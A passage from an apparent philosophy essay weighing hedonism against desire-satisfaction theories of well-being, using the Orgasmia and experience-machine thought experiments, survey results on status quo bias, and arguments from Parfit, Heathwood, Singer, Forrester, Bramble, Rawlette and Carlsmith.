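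### Status quo bias

A more serious worry is status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever situation one is already in. One of its causes is loss aversion, which means that people mind losing something more than they like gaining something of equal value. Suppose a woman values the extra pleasure of the machine at $P$ and contact with reality at $R$, and a loss counts $\lambda$ times as much with her as an equal gain. If she is in the real world, she enters the machine only if

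$$P > \lambda R.$$

If she is already in the machine, she leaves only if

$$R > \lambda P.$$

Let $P$ be 10, $R$ be 8 and $\lambda$ be 2. She won't enter, because 10 is less than 16, and she won't leave, because 8 is less than 20. If we saw only her refusal to enter, we would conclude that she cared more about reality, even though she cares more about pleasure.

In 1994 Adam Kolber suggested testing for this bias by asking people whether they would leave a machine they were already in. Felipe De Brigard (2010) ran such a test with 72 American undergraduates. In his story, a man comes to your door and tells you that your whole life has been a simulation, because somebody plugged your brain into a machine by mistake. You can go back to your real life, or stay and forget the conversation. Each student read one of three versions, which gave different information about the real life.

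In De Brigard's survey, only 13 percent of students wanted to leave the machine when told that their real life was in prison. This is a poor measure of how much people value reality, since someone can value it a great deal and still not want to live in prison. A defender of the status quo explanation can reply that in a survey by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018), 74 percent refused to enter a machine even to escape a mostly unpleasant future. The results differ sharply, but the two surveys used different stories and different people. When De Brigard told students nothing about their real lives, 54 percent wanted to leave, which is about 13 people out of 24 if his three groups were equal in size.

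Some who chose to stay may also have had good reasons. A student who stays keeps the only parents and friends she has ever known, even if they are simulated. Her attachment to them isn't obviously a bias.

Weijers tried to reduce the bias by asking students about a stranger, Boris, who discovers that he has been moving between reality and a machine without noticing. He has spent half his life in each, and nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. When asked which Boris should choose for the rest of his life, considering only what was best for him, 55 percent of the students chose the machine and 45 percent chose reality.

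The share of respondents who preferred reality fell from 84 to 45 percent between Weijers's two surveys. We can't attribute the whole drop to status quo bias, because Boris's story also takes readers' own families out of the choice and tells them how much he enjoyed the machine. But the result weakens Nozick's argument. If nearly everyone rejects the machine, the best explanation may be that contact with reality is good for people, but this is harder to argue when changing the story leaves opinion almost evenly split. Still, 45 percent thought that Boris would be better off with less pleasure, which no consistent hedonist would say.

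A reader who compares Orgasmia with her own world may also prefer her own because it is familiar. The comparison between two equally happy mathematicians avoids this, since the reader doesn't live in either of their worlds.

### Surveys closer to Orgasmia

Hindriks and Douven's pill has more in common with Orgasmia than the experience machine does. People take it every day for the rest of their lives, it makes their experiences almost exclusively pleasurable, and it has no long-term effects on their health. They stay in the real world and see it as it is. In the survey, 53 percent accepted the pill and 29 percent accepted the machine.

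This suggests that many people would welcome constant happiness if they could keep their real lives. They might not welcome Orgasmia, where they would fail at whatever else they cared about. The question didn't include that condition, so a mathematician could take the pill and still prove her theorem.

The 47 percent who refused the pill raise a problem for the objector. Buscicchi argues that the choice they faced was between pleasure and having feelings that suit the situation, not between pleasure and reality. The mother who feels marvellous beside her sick daughter is an extreme example of unsuitable feelings, and readers may recoil from her for that reason rather than because her daughter stays ill. The objector can test this by asking about an equally happy mother whose daughter recovers. Neither mother's happiness depends on what happens to her child, so if the second mother still seems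 better off, something else must explain the difference. The test isn't perfect, because the second mother's happiness happens to suit her situation.

In a survey at a Chinese university, Kelly Inglis (2021) described a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that produces a constant high like that of heroin, with no simulated life. Only 5.3 percent of respondents said that this was a good future that we should desire to achieve. Inglis took this as evidence against hedonism, but the people in her imagined future have lost nearly everything except pleasure. Respondents might have rejected it because it seemed boring or disgusting, or because they thought it would be morally wrong to do this to everyone. Ordinary life continues in orgasmia, so we can't predict from her result how people would judge that case.

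### Whether the machine also troubles desire theory

Many philosophers think that desire theories have no difficulty with the experience machine. Most people want to live in the real world, so a desire theorist can say that the machine would be bad for them because it would frustrate that desire. But Dan Lowe and Joseph Stenberg argue in *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism* (2017) that if the machine is a serious problem for hedonism, it is also one for desire theory.

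Desire theory has trouble with people who want what the machine offers. Suppose the gardener asks to plug in for life. He wants only to feel good, so he gets everything he wants, and desire theory implies that his life in the machine goes very well for him. Buscicchi notes that Bramble makes a similar point about the minority of people who say they would plug in. De Lazari-Radek and Singer add that if a person wants only mental states, desire theory implies the same thing about how well her life goes as a mental state theory does. Anyone who thinks that a life in the machine is a poor one, whoever lives it, will therefore object to both theories.

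But the machine is less obviously bad for the gardener than for the mathematician, because he loses nothing he wants, while she would lose something she cares about. A desire theorist can accept that the gardener's life goes well and say that readers who disagree are imagining themselves in the tank, with their own wants. The surveys don't settle this, because none of the questions described here was about someone who wants only pleasure.

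The gardener's case doesn't help hedonists either, because they also have to say that his life in the machine goes very well. It favours objective list theories. These are compatible with premise 4, because that premise doesn't imply that people who get everything they want must have good lives.

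## What happens if people's wants are changed as well

Suppose engineers also change what people in Orgasmia want, so that they want only what they already have. The mathematician now wants to spend her days at her desk and go home in a good mood, which she already does. The mother wants her daughter to be just as she is. Both women are as happy as before, but premise 3 no longer applies to them because they have no unsatisfied preferences.

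Many readers will like this world no better than Orgasmia, and some will like it less. The hedonist can use this reaction against the objection. If people recoil from a world where nobody lacks anything she wants, perhaps unmet wants weren't what made them recoil from Orgasmia either. The objector doesn't have to answer, since premise 4 is about people who do have unmet wants, but her case would be stronger if preferences could explain both reactions. She can try to show that they do in several ways, all of which have drawbacks.

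### Adding up every satisfied want

Suppose we again add the strengths of satisfied wants and subtract those of frustrated ones. The mathematician wants her happy feelings with a strength of 5 and wants to prove the theorem with a strength of 8. In Orgasmia she scores 5 − 8 = −3. If the engineers erase her want for the theorem, she scores 5. If they also give her a want of strength 8 for something she already has, such as a view of the river, she scores 13, the same as she would have scored by proving the theorem. This theory therefore implies that the engineers have done her as much good as a proof would have, so it can't explain what is wrong with the change.

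Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, calls theories of this kind Summative and gives an example against them. He offers to inject you with a drug that will make you wake every morning from then on with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. Parfit will give you ample supplies of the drug. The injections and their after-effects don't feel good or bad either, and you will spend the rest of each day as you do now.

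You would probably rather not become an addict, and would mildly regret it afterwards. If this regret has a strength of 3 and each morning's craving has a strength of 20, every day adds 17 to your score, and a Summative theory implies that Parfit has made your life better. He finds this implausible, and thinks that people who aren't hedonists can too.

Parfit rejects the obvious repair of ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have, because someone in great pain strongly wants to be out of that state and would much prefer not to have this desire. If we ignored it, we would have to say that great pain can't be bad for that person.

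Some desire theorists think the drug case is less damaging to their view than it looks. Heathwood's *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”* points out that it is hard to imagine someone who badly wants an injection, knows she is getting it, still wants it while she gets it, and feels no pleasure. On Parfit's own account of pleasure, such a person is impossible. If the injections are pleasant, the drug is like a harmless food that you come to crave every day after a friend introduces you to it. Heathwood also thinks the word "addict" prejudices us, since addiction normally causes distress or serious trouble.

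In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood distinguishes being disposed to get something from being genuinely attracted to it, and proposes that only attraction bears on welfare. Satisfying a craving that made you inject a drug without attracting you to it would then add nothing to your welfare. This may solve the problem of the drug, but not that of the engineers, who can make people genuinely attracted to whatever they have.

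### Preferences about a whole life

Parfit's solution is to count only global preferences, which are about one's whole life, or some part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer a life without the addiction, and once addicted you would prefer to be cured. A Global theory counts these two preferences and ignores the morning cravings, because you already took the cravings into account when you decided which life you preferred.

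The theory also seems to explain our reaction to the engineers. If we had described both lives to the mathematician before the change, she would have chosen to keep caring about her theorem, even at the risk of never proving it.

But the engineers can change people's global preferences too. Parfit's addict always regrets the drug, whereas people in the engineers' world could look back with delight on their whole lives, including what the engineers did to them. After the change, they would have no regrets for a Global theory to count.

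Parfit also cannot rely only on what the mathematician preferred beforehand, because he argues that we must consult the preferences people would have in each alternative. He imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*. He stays at home and is glad he did, but if he had gone to the party he might have been glad of that. When he would be glad of either choice, Parfit compares how glad he would be. If he would be only mildly glad of the party but very glad of *King Lear*, then *King Lear* gives him the better evening. By this test, the mathematician's new life is better if the engineers make her gladder of it than she would have been of her old one.

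Heathwood has other doubts about global preferences. Few desires are bigger than the young Parfit's hope of becoming a philosopher, yet it isn't a desire about a whole life. Heathwood also imagines someone whose severe religious upbringing left her with a preference against innocent pleasures she regularly enjoys. He sees no reason for this preference to count for more than her stronger daily desires just because it is more general.

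### Judging by the wants people had before

The objector could instead judge the change by the wants people had before it. In *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, St. Jules defends this kind of answer with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Arneson. In the example, Arneson is married to Sam, loves his family and friends, and is devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that would make him want only to learn about the world. If he took it, he would leave Sam, his friends and his career, live modestly, and read science happily and obsessively for the rest of his life. His life is already good, but the pill would improve it by every general measure of subjective well-being, including the satisfaction of his desires. He wouldn't be deceived about anything.

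If only the total matters, Arneson should take the pill, and if he refused, he would be better off if somebody slipped it into his food. Sam and the rest of the family could take pills too, so that nobody would miss anyone. St. Jules objects that this lets any attachment be replaced by a stronger or better satisfied one. John Rawls complained that such theories turn us into "bare persons", ready to abandon any loyalty for greater satisfaction. St. Jules thinks that if Arneson would rather honour his present attachments, taking the pill could be worse for him, because it is worse by the standards of everything he cares about.

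One reply is that people are often wrong about their own good. A boy who refuses to learn to read may be neglecting wants he will have when he is older, and we can overrule him for their sake. St. Jules answers that the boy will have those wants whether or not we teach him, but Arneson will have the wants the pill would give him only if he takes it, so he doesn't neglect any wants he will ever have by refusing.

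Another reply is that the pill would be good for Arneson, but manipulating people is wrong. St. Jules doubts that this explains the problem. If the pill were better for him, a rule against manipulation would stop you from doing what was best for him, but give you no reason to stop someone else from doing it. Arneson suggests that the two sets of wants are too different to compare, so if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. But then we would also have no reason to keep the pills away from the friend.

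St. Jules favours what he calls preference-affecting views, on which it is good to satisfy people's preferences but neutral to create new preferences and satisfy those. Some versions count only the preferences that already exist, while others count only those that will exist whatever we choose. Either way, the mathematician's new delight in her view of the river can't make up for the loss of what she cared about before.

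This works only if a want still counts after the person has lost it. Parfit gives a reason to think that some wants do. He imagines an exile who has tried hard to be a good parent and will never hear from his children again. Unknown to him, their lives go badly because of mistakes he made in raising them. Parfit says that if we count this as bad for the exile, we should say the same if his children's lives go badly only after he dies, because his death ensures only that he will never know. A dead man has no wants, so if his failure as a parent can still be bad for him, it could also be bad for the mathematician that nobody proves the theorem she used to care about.

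Judging by earlier wants has awkward results in other cases, though. In *The Desire Machine*, Forrester (2024) points out that if you stop wanting something, you stop trying to get it, so it becomes less likely to happen. Judged by your present wants, losing almost any of them is therefore a mistake, and you should never have given up the wants you had as a child. Heathwood describes someone who has no desire to try an unfamiliar cuisine but would love it if she did. Judged by her present wants, her usual dull dinner is better for her, which is hard to believe.

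In Heathwood's *Brand-New Life*, a case similar to Arneson's pill, a billionaire offers to move you to a city that doesn't appeal to you, with friends you don't want and a career that doesn't interest you. You can never go back, but a "complacency pill" will gradually make you want all of it, and you will end up with far more satisfied desires than you have now. Heathwood suspects that very few people with decent lives would even consider the offer. But if we always judge by a person's actual wants, which life is better for you depends on which one you choose. If you refuse, the new life would have been worse for you, but if you accept, its wants become your actual wants, and it is better for you than the old life would have been.

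To avoid this, Heathwood judges each life by the wants a person has while living it. He concludes that the Brand-New Life is better for you, although he wouldn't choose it himself. He thinks refusing it needn't be irrational, because it can be rational to aim at something other than your own good. He leaves open what exactly makes the refusal rational. His view implies that the engineers have benefited everyone, but that people might still be reasonable to resist them.

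The view that earlier wants count also gives a weaker objection to changing people's wants in Orgasmia than in the ordinary world. St. Jules quotes an example from Dale Dorsey in which Faith, an Air Force pilot, has one set of tests left before she can become an astronaut. She would pass them, but she could instead take a pill that would make her content to stay on Earth. Dorsey thinks she owes it to herself to become an astronaut. If Faith were certain to fail the tests, the pill would look much more sensible. The mathematician in Orgasmia is like Faith in this second case. Her theorem stays unproved whether or not the engineers change her, so by her earlier standards the only extra harm they do her is to frustrate her wish not to be changed.

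### Wants as debts

One can also deny that satisfying a new want is good at all. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) defends what he calls antifrustrationism, the doctrine that having a satisfied preference and having no preference are equally good, other things being equal. On this view, frustrated preferences are bad, and satisfying a preference only prevents its frustration. The Center for Reducing Suffering notes that antifrustrationism rejects the idea that only our experiences can directly affect our well-being. An antifrustrationist can therefore say that the mathematician's failure is bad for her even though she feels superb.

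Peter Singer proposed a similar model in reply to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Hart had asked why a preference utilitarian shouldn't kill one person and create another, if new preferences are as good as old ones. Singer (2011) answers in *Taking Life* that satisfying a preference someone already has is very different from creating a preference in order to satisfy it. We don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water. We might take a walk before a big dinner to work up an appetite, but that is because we already want the pleasure of eating hungrily. Singer therefore compares an unsatisfied preference to a debit in a moral ledger. Satisfying the preference only cancels the debit.

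The table applies these ideas to the mathematician, using the same strengths as before. The last column also counts frustrated wants she no longer has, on the assumption that her want for the engineers to leave her alone had a strength of 4.

| | Satisfied minus frustrated wants | Frustration only, present wants | Frustration only, past wants included |
|---|---|---|---|
| She stays in Orgasmia | −3 | −8 | −8 |
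| The engineers erase her want for the theorem | 5 | 0 | −12 |
| They also give her a new, satisfied want | 13 | 0 | −12 |
| She keeps her want and proves the theorem | 13 | 0 | 0 |

If we count only present wants, antifrustrationism doesn't explain what is wrong with the engineers' world. That world contains no frustration, so no world could be better by this standard, and erasing the want is exactly as good as proving the theorem. If her past wants count too, the change leaves her worse off, and no number of new satisfied wants can make up for it. This is the best explanation a preference theorist can give of why it would be bad to change people who already care about other things.

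Its drawback becomes clear when we consider creating people. Singer likes the debit model partly because it explains two common beliefs. Most of us think it wrong to have a child who will live in misery for a year or two and then die, but we don't think we have to have a child just because she would be happy. On the debit model, the miserable child brings debts that nobody can cancel, while the happy child's debts are cancelled, which leaves the balance unchanged.

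But even a very happy child won't get everything she wants. On the debit view, her unfulfilled wants leave a small debt, so it would have been better, other things being equal, not to have had her. Singer recognises that this implies it would have been better if none of us had been born. *empty universe* (2011), a blog post about Singer's argument, observes that the debit view ranks a universe without sentient life above universes full of people, because only the empty one has no unfulfilled wants.

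Suppose a couple can have either an ordinary child, who will get 99 percent of what she wants, or a child engineered to want only what she will get. The model also implies, strangely, that they should choose the engineered child, even if the ordinary child would have a far richer life. The engineered child will have no unmet wants, and she had no earlier wants for the engineers to violate. By the same reasoning, hedonium, which has no wants at all, would be as good a choice as the engineered child.

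Singer avoids the conclusion that nobody should have been born by accepting that some things, such as pleasure, have value that doesn't depend on preferences. McMahan (2025), in *Are animals*, argues that this puts Singer in a dilemma. If the pleasure in a new life can outweigh its frustrated wants, then the pleasure in enough new lives can outweigh one person's frustrated want to go on living. Killing people to make room for others would then be permissible in principle, which Singer wanted to deny. If pleasure can never outweigh a frustrated want, having children is wrong after all. Counting pleasure wouldn't help against the engineers anyway, because their world has as much pleasure as Orgasmia and none of its frustration.

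McMahan also thinks the debit model gets most of our wants wrong. It fits what Bernard Williams called conditional desires, such as the desire for a drink of water, which matter only if we are going to be alive. But we also have categorical desires, which give us reasons to stay alive, such as a mathematician's desire to prove a theorem. We are born without categorical desires and acquire them as we grow up. If satisfying one only brought us back to zero, preference satisfaction could never make anyone's life good. We would have reason to avoid acquiring new interests, since each would bring a risk of frustration and no prospect of gain.

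If McMahan is right, new wants can be good for people, so the objector needs another reason why the engineers' new wants aren't. McMahan offers one when he adds that new wants make a person's life better only if she stays psychologically continuous with her earlier self. An overnight change in everything she cares about might fail this test, but a gradual one would probably pass. Heathwood makes his complacency pill work slowly for this reason.

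### People who never wanted anything else

People who never had other wants are harder to account for. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), technicians grow human embryos in bottles and prepare them for one of five castes. Nurses show picture books and roses to babies who will become low-caste workers. When the babies crawl towards the books and roses, alarms and electric shocks terrify them. After about two hundred repetitions, they will hate books and flowers for life. Recordings played at night teach the children of another caste to be glad they belong to it. One of the rulers says of the citizens that "they get what they want, and they never want what they can't get".

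We can't say much against this by appealing to the wants people had beforehand. A baby who reaches for a picture book wants something, but a few seconds of interest can't explain why it is bad for a grown man never to read. The embryos had no wants at all. Global preferences don't help either, since most of the citizens like their lives as a whole. An antifrustrationist would have to say that, as far as wants go, it is better to create these citizens than people like us.

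If we ask what the citizens would have wanted after an ordinary upbringing, the answer depends on which ordinary upbringing we choose, because someone raised in a monastery wants different things from someone raised in a family of bankers. We have no reason to choose one of these upbringings as the standard unless we already think that some wants are worth having.

A hedonist can also point out that the novel is a poor test. The babies suffer from the shocks, the adults need a drug called soma to get through bad moods, and a few misfits are miserable. Readers may also be reacting to the caste system. We can leave all of this out of the engineers' world.

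Philosophers and economists have studied a less extreme version of the problem, called adaptive preferences, in which people's preferences adjust to fit what they can get. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster asked why satisfying people's wants should be our standard of justice if their circumstances have shaped those wants. He distinguished the fox, whose wants change without his noticing, from a person who deliberately trains herself to want what she can have.

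The economist Amartya Sen wrote about beggars, landless labourers and overworked wives who learn to take pleasure in small mercies because they dare not hope for more. If we measured their welfare by pleasure or satisfied desire, we would think them much better off than they are. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), described severely malnourished women in southern India whose village had no reliable clean water. They seemed to feel no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation differently.

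A preference theorist can explain Nussbaum's example by counting only the wants that people would keep if they knew more. When the women learned more, they wanted clean water. The teacher on dialysis still wants her health back, so the theorist doesn't need this correction in her case. But if she had stopped wanting her health, and learning about kidney transplants didn't make her want it again, her informed wants would no longer explain why her illness is bad for her. The engineers can change everyone so that learning more wouldn't bring back their old wants. Their mathematician can read a full account of what they did to her, remember how she used to feel about the theorem, and still not care about it.

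The objector might say that wants don't count if they come from a process like the engineers'. If so, satisfying the mathematician's new wants isn't good for her, but we still haven't found anything that is bad for her. Sen and Nussbaum fill this gap by looking at what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can read and are adequately fed. This explains why the women were badly off even before they complained, but the explanation no longer depends on what they wanted.

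### The desire machine

Forrester adapts the engineers' world into an argument against desire theories. His desire machine performs minor brain surgery that makes you want everything that actually happens. You then go back to your real life, and nothing ever frustrates you again. Since you approve of everything, you lose any motivation to change things and sink into "a pitiable lethargy". Forrester thinks entering the machine clearly wouldn't be good for you, yet both hedonism and desire theory imply that it would be.

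He arrives at the desire machine by asking when it makes sense to change what we want. If we judged by our earlier wants, we would never outgrow what we wanted at age five. If we judge by our later wants, a person choosing between a new desire to go to Mars and a new desire to take up woodworking should choose the desire for woodworking, because she is more likely to satisfy it. That sounds like good advice, but by the same reasoning it is even wiser to want things that have already happened, which is what the desire machine makes people want.

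A desire theorist could try to keep people out of the machine by allowing only changes that make their wants more coherent, since such changes are usually modest. A person's wants are incoherent if, for example, she wants both a thing and its opposite, or wants something while wishing that she didn't. Forrester objects that adults' wants are not just a more coherent version of what they wanted at five, though the change is perfectly appropriate. He adds that wants can be coherent and terrible, as when Stalin formed a desire to send his enemies to Siberia. The rule also explains, at most, why you shouldn't enter the machine. Someone who had spent her whole life in it would still have a very high level of welfare.

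Forrester's own answer is that wants can be more or less fitting, just as fear fits a dangerous animal better than a harmless one. The more desirable the thing you want, the better it is for you to get it. If $s_i$ is the strength of a satisfied want and $f_i$ is how fitting it is, from 0 to 1, we can write his idea as

$$W = \sum_i f_i\, s_i.$$

A want for a proof might have a fittingness of 0.9, and a want for things to stay exactly as they are might have 0.1. If both have a strength of 8, multiplying strength by fittingness gives the mathematician 7.2 for the proof and 0.8 for the engineers' substitute. Her life after the change is therefore much worse than one in which she proves the theorem.

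What it is fitting to want can vary between creatures. Forrester says it is fitting for his dog, but not for him, to want dog food. He accepts that the theory is no longer purely subjective, because it uses a standard that doesn't come from a person's own wants. An objector who adopts the theory can condemn the engineers' world, but she no longer relies on preferences alone and has to explain why some things are more desirable than others.

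Forrester can explain why changing the mathematician's wants is a poor substitute for a proof, but not why some people think it makes Orgasmia worse. The theory adds up only satisfied wants, so her frustrated want for a proof contributes nothing to her score in Orgasmia. She loses nothing when the engineers erase it, and the new want adds 0.8. To explain why some people think she is worse off, Forrester would need to add that it is bad in itself not to want what is worth wanting.

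The lethargy is also a distraction. Nearly everyone will pity a person who never gets out of her chair, and she may be neglecting other people. The engineers could instead make the mathematician want to go to work, help her students and fill her notebooks, and she would do all three. She would then have everything she wants and plenty of energy, so readers who still think something is missing from her life must have a reason other than lethargy.

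### Creatures that want nothing more

Some creatures have never had any of the wants that the mathematician lost. In Plato's dialogue *Philebus*, Socrates asks Protarchus whether he would be content to spend his whole life enjoying the greatest pleasures. Protarchus says that he would need nothing else. Socrates replies that without memory, knowledge, judgement and reasoning, Protarchus could not remember past pleasure, predict future pleasure, or even realise that he was enjoying himself now. Socrates says this would be the life of a mollusc, and Protarchus has no answer.

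Roger Crisp described a similar creature in his 1997 book about Mill's utilitarianism. In his example, you are a soul in heaven waiting for a life on Earth, and an angel offers you a choice. You can be the composer Joseph Haydn, who will write wonderful music, enjoy success and honour, and die at 77. Or you can be an oyster that feels only mild sensual pleasure, like a very drunk person floating in a warm bath. When you ask for Haydn's life, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as you like.

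A hedonist who simply adds up pleasure has to say that the oyster's life is better than Haydn's if it is long enough. If Haydn enjoys his 77 years 60 times as intensely as the oyster enjoys its life, the oyster's total pleasure exceeds his after 60 × 77 = 4,620 years. Many people would still choose Haydn's life over a million years as the oyster.

Preference theories don't clearly do better than hedonism. If we count only frustrated wants, the oyster is better off than Haydn on its first day, because Haydn surely wanted some things he never got. If we also count satisfied wants, and the oyster wants its mild pleasure while it has it, its total eventually exceeds Haydn's, just as it does under hedonism. Global preferences don't help us compare the two lives, because an oyster can't have a view about its life as a whole. The soul in heaven prefers Haydn's life, but it isn't an oyster yet, so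 its preference isn't the oyster's.

Parfit rejects Summative theories partly because of a similar choice, between fifty excellent years and an endless life that is barely worth living. Heathwood defends the endless life with a series of small steps. A life twice as long as the excellent one, and 95 percent as good at each moment, seems better. Doubling the length again, with another 5 percent drop in quality, seems better still. Each step multiplies total well-being by 1.9, and after about ninety steps the quality has fallen to 1 percent of its original level. If each life is better than the one before it, the last is better than the first. This is a serious argument for very long, dull human lives. It is less convincing for oysters, because somewhere between Haydn and the oyster there must be a creature that can no longer follow a tune or make a plan, and that loss may lower the quality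 of life by more than 5 percent.

Crisp's oyster has weak pleasures, so a hedonist can at least explain why any one day of its life is poor. He can't give that explanation for Plato's mollusc, which has the greatest pleasures there are. The mollusc is therefore a better comparison for the mathematician after the engineers have changed her, though unlike the mollusc she can still think and remember.

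A preference theorist can explain why Protarchus wouldn't want to become a mollusc, since he has human wants and would lose nearly everything he cares about. But this doesn't explain why a mollusc's life would be poor for a creature that was always a mollusc. The preference theorist can say that it isn't poor, and that we think it is only because we imagine ourselves in the creature's place. Someone who doesn't find this convincing needs an explanation other than frustrated wants, such as the objective list theorist's, that the creature has no knowledge or friends.

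Premise 4 allows such an explanation, but an objector who accepts it can't assume that everyone who dislikes Orgasmia is reacting to frustration. Some readers may think the mathematician's life there is poor simply because she never proves anything, and would think so even if she had never wanted to.

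## Whether it is bad to miss what you want if you feel no worse for it

Hedonists about welfare and their critics disagree about premise 4, which implies that missing the proof is bad for the mathematician even though she feels good. Nelson (2020), in *A Defense of Basic Prudential Hedonism*, denies this. He counts failure and frustrated desires among the things that make no difference in themselves to how good a person's life is for her. On his view, thirty years without a proof have not in themselves made the mathematician's life any worse for her.

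Many people find that hard to believe, so a hedonist needs an argument for it.

### Harm without any change in experience

Berkovski (2012), in *The Possibility of Modified Hedonism*, describes a case that makes hedonism look like common sense. Silvio develops cancer shortly before he dies in a car accident. The tumours cause no symptoms, he is as strong as ever, and he never learns that he is ill. He is less healthy than he would have been without the cancer, but it is hard to believe that his life went any worse. A hedonist can explain this by saying that illness is bad for us only because of how it makes us feel, and will then want to treat every other supposed good the same way.

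This conclusion is hasty. Most people want to be healthy because of what health lets them do and how long it lets them live, and Silvio's tumours affected neither. A desire theorist can therefore agree that he lost nothing. The daughter in Orgasmia is different, because her disease keeps her from walking to school and will probably shorten her life, although it doesn't make anybody unhappy.

The general principle behind the hedonist's reading of Silvio's case is the experience requirement, which is that something can benefit or harm a person only if it affects what her experience is like. Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, considers it the best reason to be a hedonist. It seems to him that an event which leaves a person's experience unchanged doesn't reach her in the way that a benefit or harm must. He knows that many philosophers don't share this intuition,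 so he offers them an argument about the dead:

1. If something could benefit or harm you without affecting your experience, it could do so after your death.
2. Nothing can benefit or harm you after your death.
3. So nothing can benefit or harm you without affecting your experience.

In support of step 2, Bramble points to artists such as Vincent van Gogh and Emily Dickinson, who were lonely and ill and despaired because almost nobody appreciated their work. Both became enormously famous after they died. If events after death could be good for people, he argues, this much success would mean that their lives weren't so unfortunate, yet we still think they were. He considers the reply that such benefits are real but always slight, but can't think of a principled reason why they would always be slight.

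A desire theorist can reply that the size of a benefit depends on how much the person wanted it, not on how many people later admire his work. Van Gogh presumably wanted recognition partly because it would have relieved his loneliness. Fame after death couldn't do that, so it could satisfy part of what he wanted without making up for years of misery. A fairer test would compare him with a painter who lived exactly the same life but whose paintings all burned soon after he died. Anyone who thinks the second painter's life was a greater failure, and worse for him, has a reason to reject step 2.

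Parfit agrees with step 1 but draws the opposite conclusion. His example of the exiled parent implies that a failure that is bad for someone who never hears of it can also be bad for him if it happens after he dies. People will side with Bramble if they are more confident that the dead can't be harmed than that a secretly betrayed husband is worse off, and with Parfit if the reverse is true.

Even if the experience requirement is true, something may still be bad for the mathematician. The requirement contradicts premise 4 as it stands, since that premise covers wants that go unmet without the person's knowledge. But the mathematician knows she has failed, and this affects her experience. She goes over the gap in her main lemma, understands what it means, and never has the experience of finishing. Her inner life differs from that of an equally happy woman with a proof.

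Bramble's argument from the experience requirement to hedonism also assumes that if benefits and harms consist in effects on our experience, they consist in effects on our pleasures and pains. He says he takes this for granted, but it needs a defence in the case of Orgasmia. The objector could replace premise 4 with the weaker claim that it is bad for a person to know she isn't getting what she intrinsically wants, even if the knowledge doesn't hurt. This claim would still refute hedonism, and it is compatible with the experience requirement as long as the knowledge makes some difference to what her experience is like.

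### Whether we can feel that pleasure is what goodness is

Other hedonists start from pleasure itself. Rawlette argues in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* that we observe its goodness directly. She imagines a scientist listing every quality found in human experience. After the colours, sounds and smells, two qualities remain that the scientist can describe only by calling one "good" or "positive" and the other "bad" or "negative". Rawlette thinks our ideas of intrinsic good and bad come from these two feelings, and that being intrinsically good simply means feeling good in this way. If Rawlette is right, premise 4 is false by definition, because an unproved theorem doesn't feel like anything.

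G. E. Moore thought that no definition of this sort could succeed, because whatever property it mentions, we can still sensibly ask whether things with that property are good. Rawlette replies that "not everything pleasant is good" makes sense only because a pleasure can have bad effects or reveal a bad character. She thinks it would be incoherent to say that pleasant feelings are intrinsically bad in every way. She may be right, but the objector to Orgasmia doesn't doubt that pleasure is good. If Rawlette's definition were correct, it should also be incoherent to say that failing to prove the theorem was bad in itself for the mathematician. Yet even people who reject that claim seem to understand it.

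Rawlette also cites some patients who, after taking morphine or having a lobotomy, report that they still feel the sensation of pain but that it no longer feels bad. She concludes that the badness of pain is a feeling in its own right. She doesn't think it can be just a tendency to avoid something, because people sometimes pull away by reflex without feeling any pain. A hedonist could say that the mathematician's failure is like pain under morphine, in that she still notices it but it no longer feels bad.

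In the Center on Long-Term Risk's essay on hedonistic and preference utilitarianism, Brian Tomasik draws a different lesson from a similar condition, pain asymbolia, in which people feel pain without finding it unpleasant. Such pain doesn't seem very bad to him either, but he suggests this is because the person no longer wants it to stop. If the bad feeling and the wish for relief disappear together, we can't tell from these patients which loss makes the pain less bad. In Orgasmia only the bad feeling is missing, and the mathematician wants her proof as much as ever. If Tomasik is right, the patients' cases give us no reason to think her failure to get the proof is harmless.

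The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects to arguing from how pleasure feels. He uses the name "meta-ethical hedonism" for the argument that we have a special, direct way of knowing that pleasure is good, have no such access to other values, and are therefore justified in believing only in the value of pleasure. He grants that pleasure has a distinctive feel and that we know this feel directly. But to say that pleasure is good is to say that there is reason to promote it, which goes beyond describing how it feels. A nihilist, who thinks that nothing matters, can agree that a hot bath feels wonderful and still ask why anyone ought to care.

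Rawlette closes this gap with her definition, and Carlsmith objects that her argument depends entirely on it. He illustrates this with a story about Phoebe, a physicist who has signed a public statement that nobody may put her in an experience machine. Her neighbour Allan, a convinced hedonist, drugs her and puts her in one anyway, because she will have more pleasure there. Another neighbour, Wendell, thinks this is wrong. He also thinks that the pleasure of his hot bath is good. A hedonist tells him to keep his belief about the bath and give up his belief about Phoebe, since he knows the pleasantness of the bath directly and goodness just means pleasantness. Wendell asks how he is supposed to know what goodness means. The hedonist can only offer to send him a book chapter, and Wendell can't know directly that the chapter is true, as he knows that the bath is pleasant.

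Wendell's intuition is about Phoebe's right to decide, not about how well her life goes, so it doesn't establish premise 4. Carlsmith also doesn't claim to have refuted hedonism, and he thinks there are other interesting arguments for it. But if he is right, the judgement that the mathematician has missed something good has the same standing as the judgement that her pleasure is good, and we have to weigh them in the ordinary way.

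### Sidgwick's appeal to reflection

Henry Sidgwick's case for hedonism, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), doesn't depend on a definition of this kind. He accepted that a person can prefer a painful truth to a comforting fiction. But he thought she then prefers a relation between her mind and the world, because her consciousness would be the same if her belief were false. He expected readers who considered the matter calmly to agree that such a relation isn't desirable in itself, apart from the consciousness that goes with it. He added that common-sense praise for knowledge, art and similar goods tends to be roughly in proportion to the happiness they produce.

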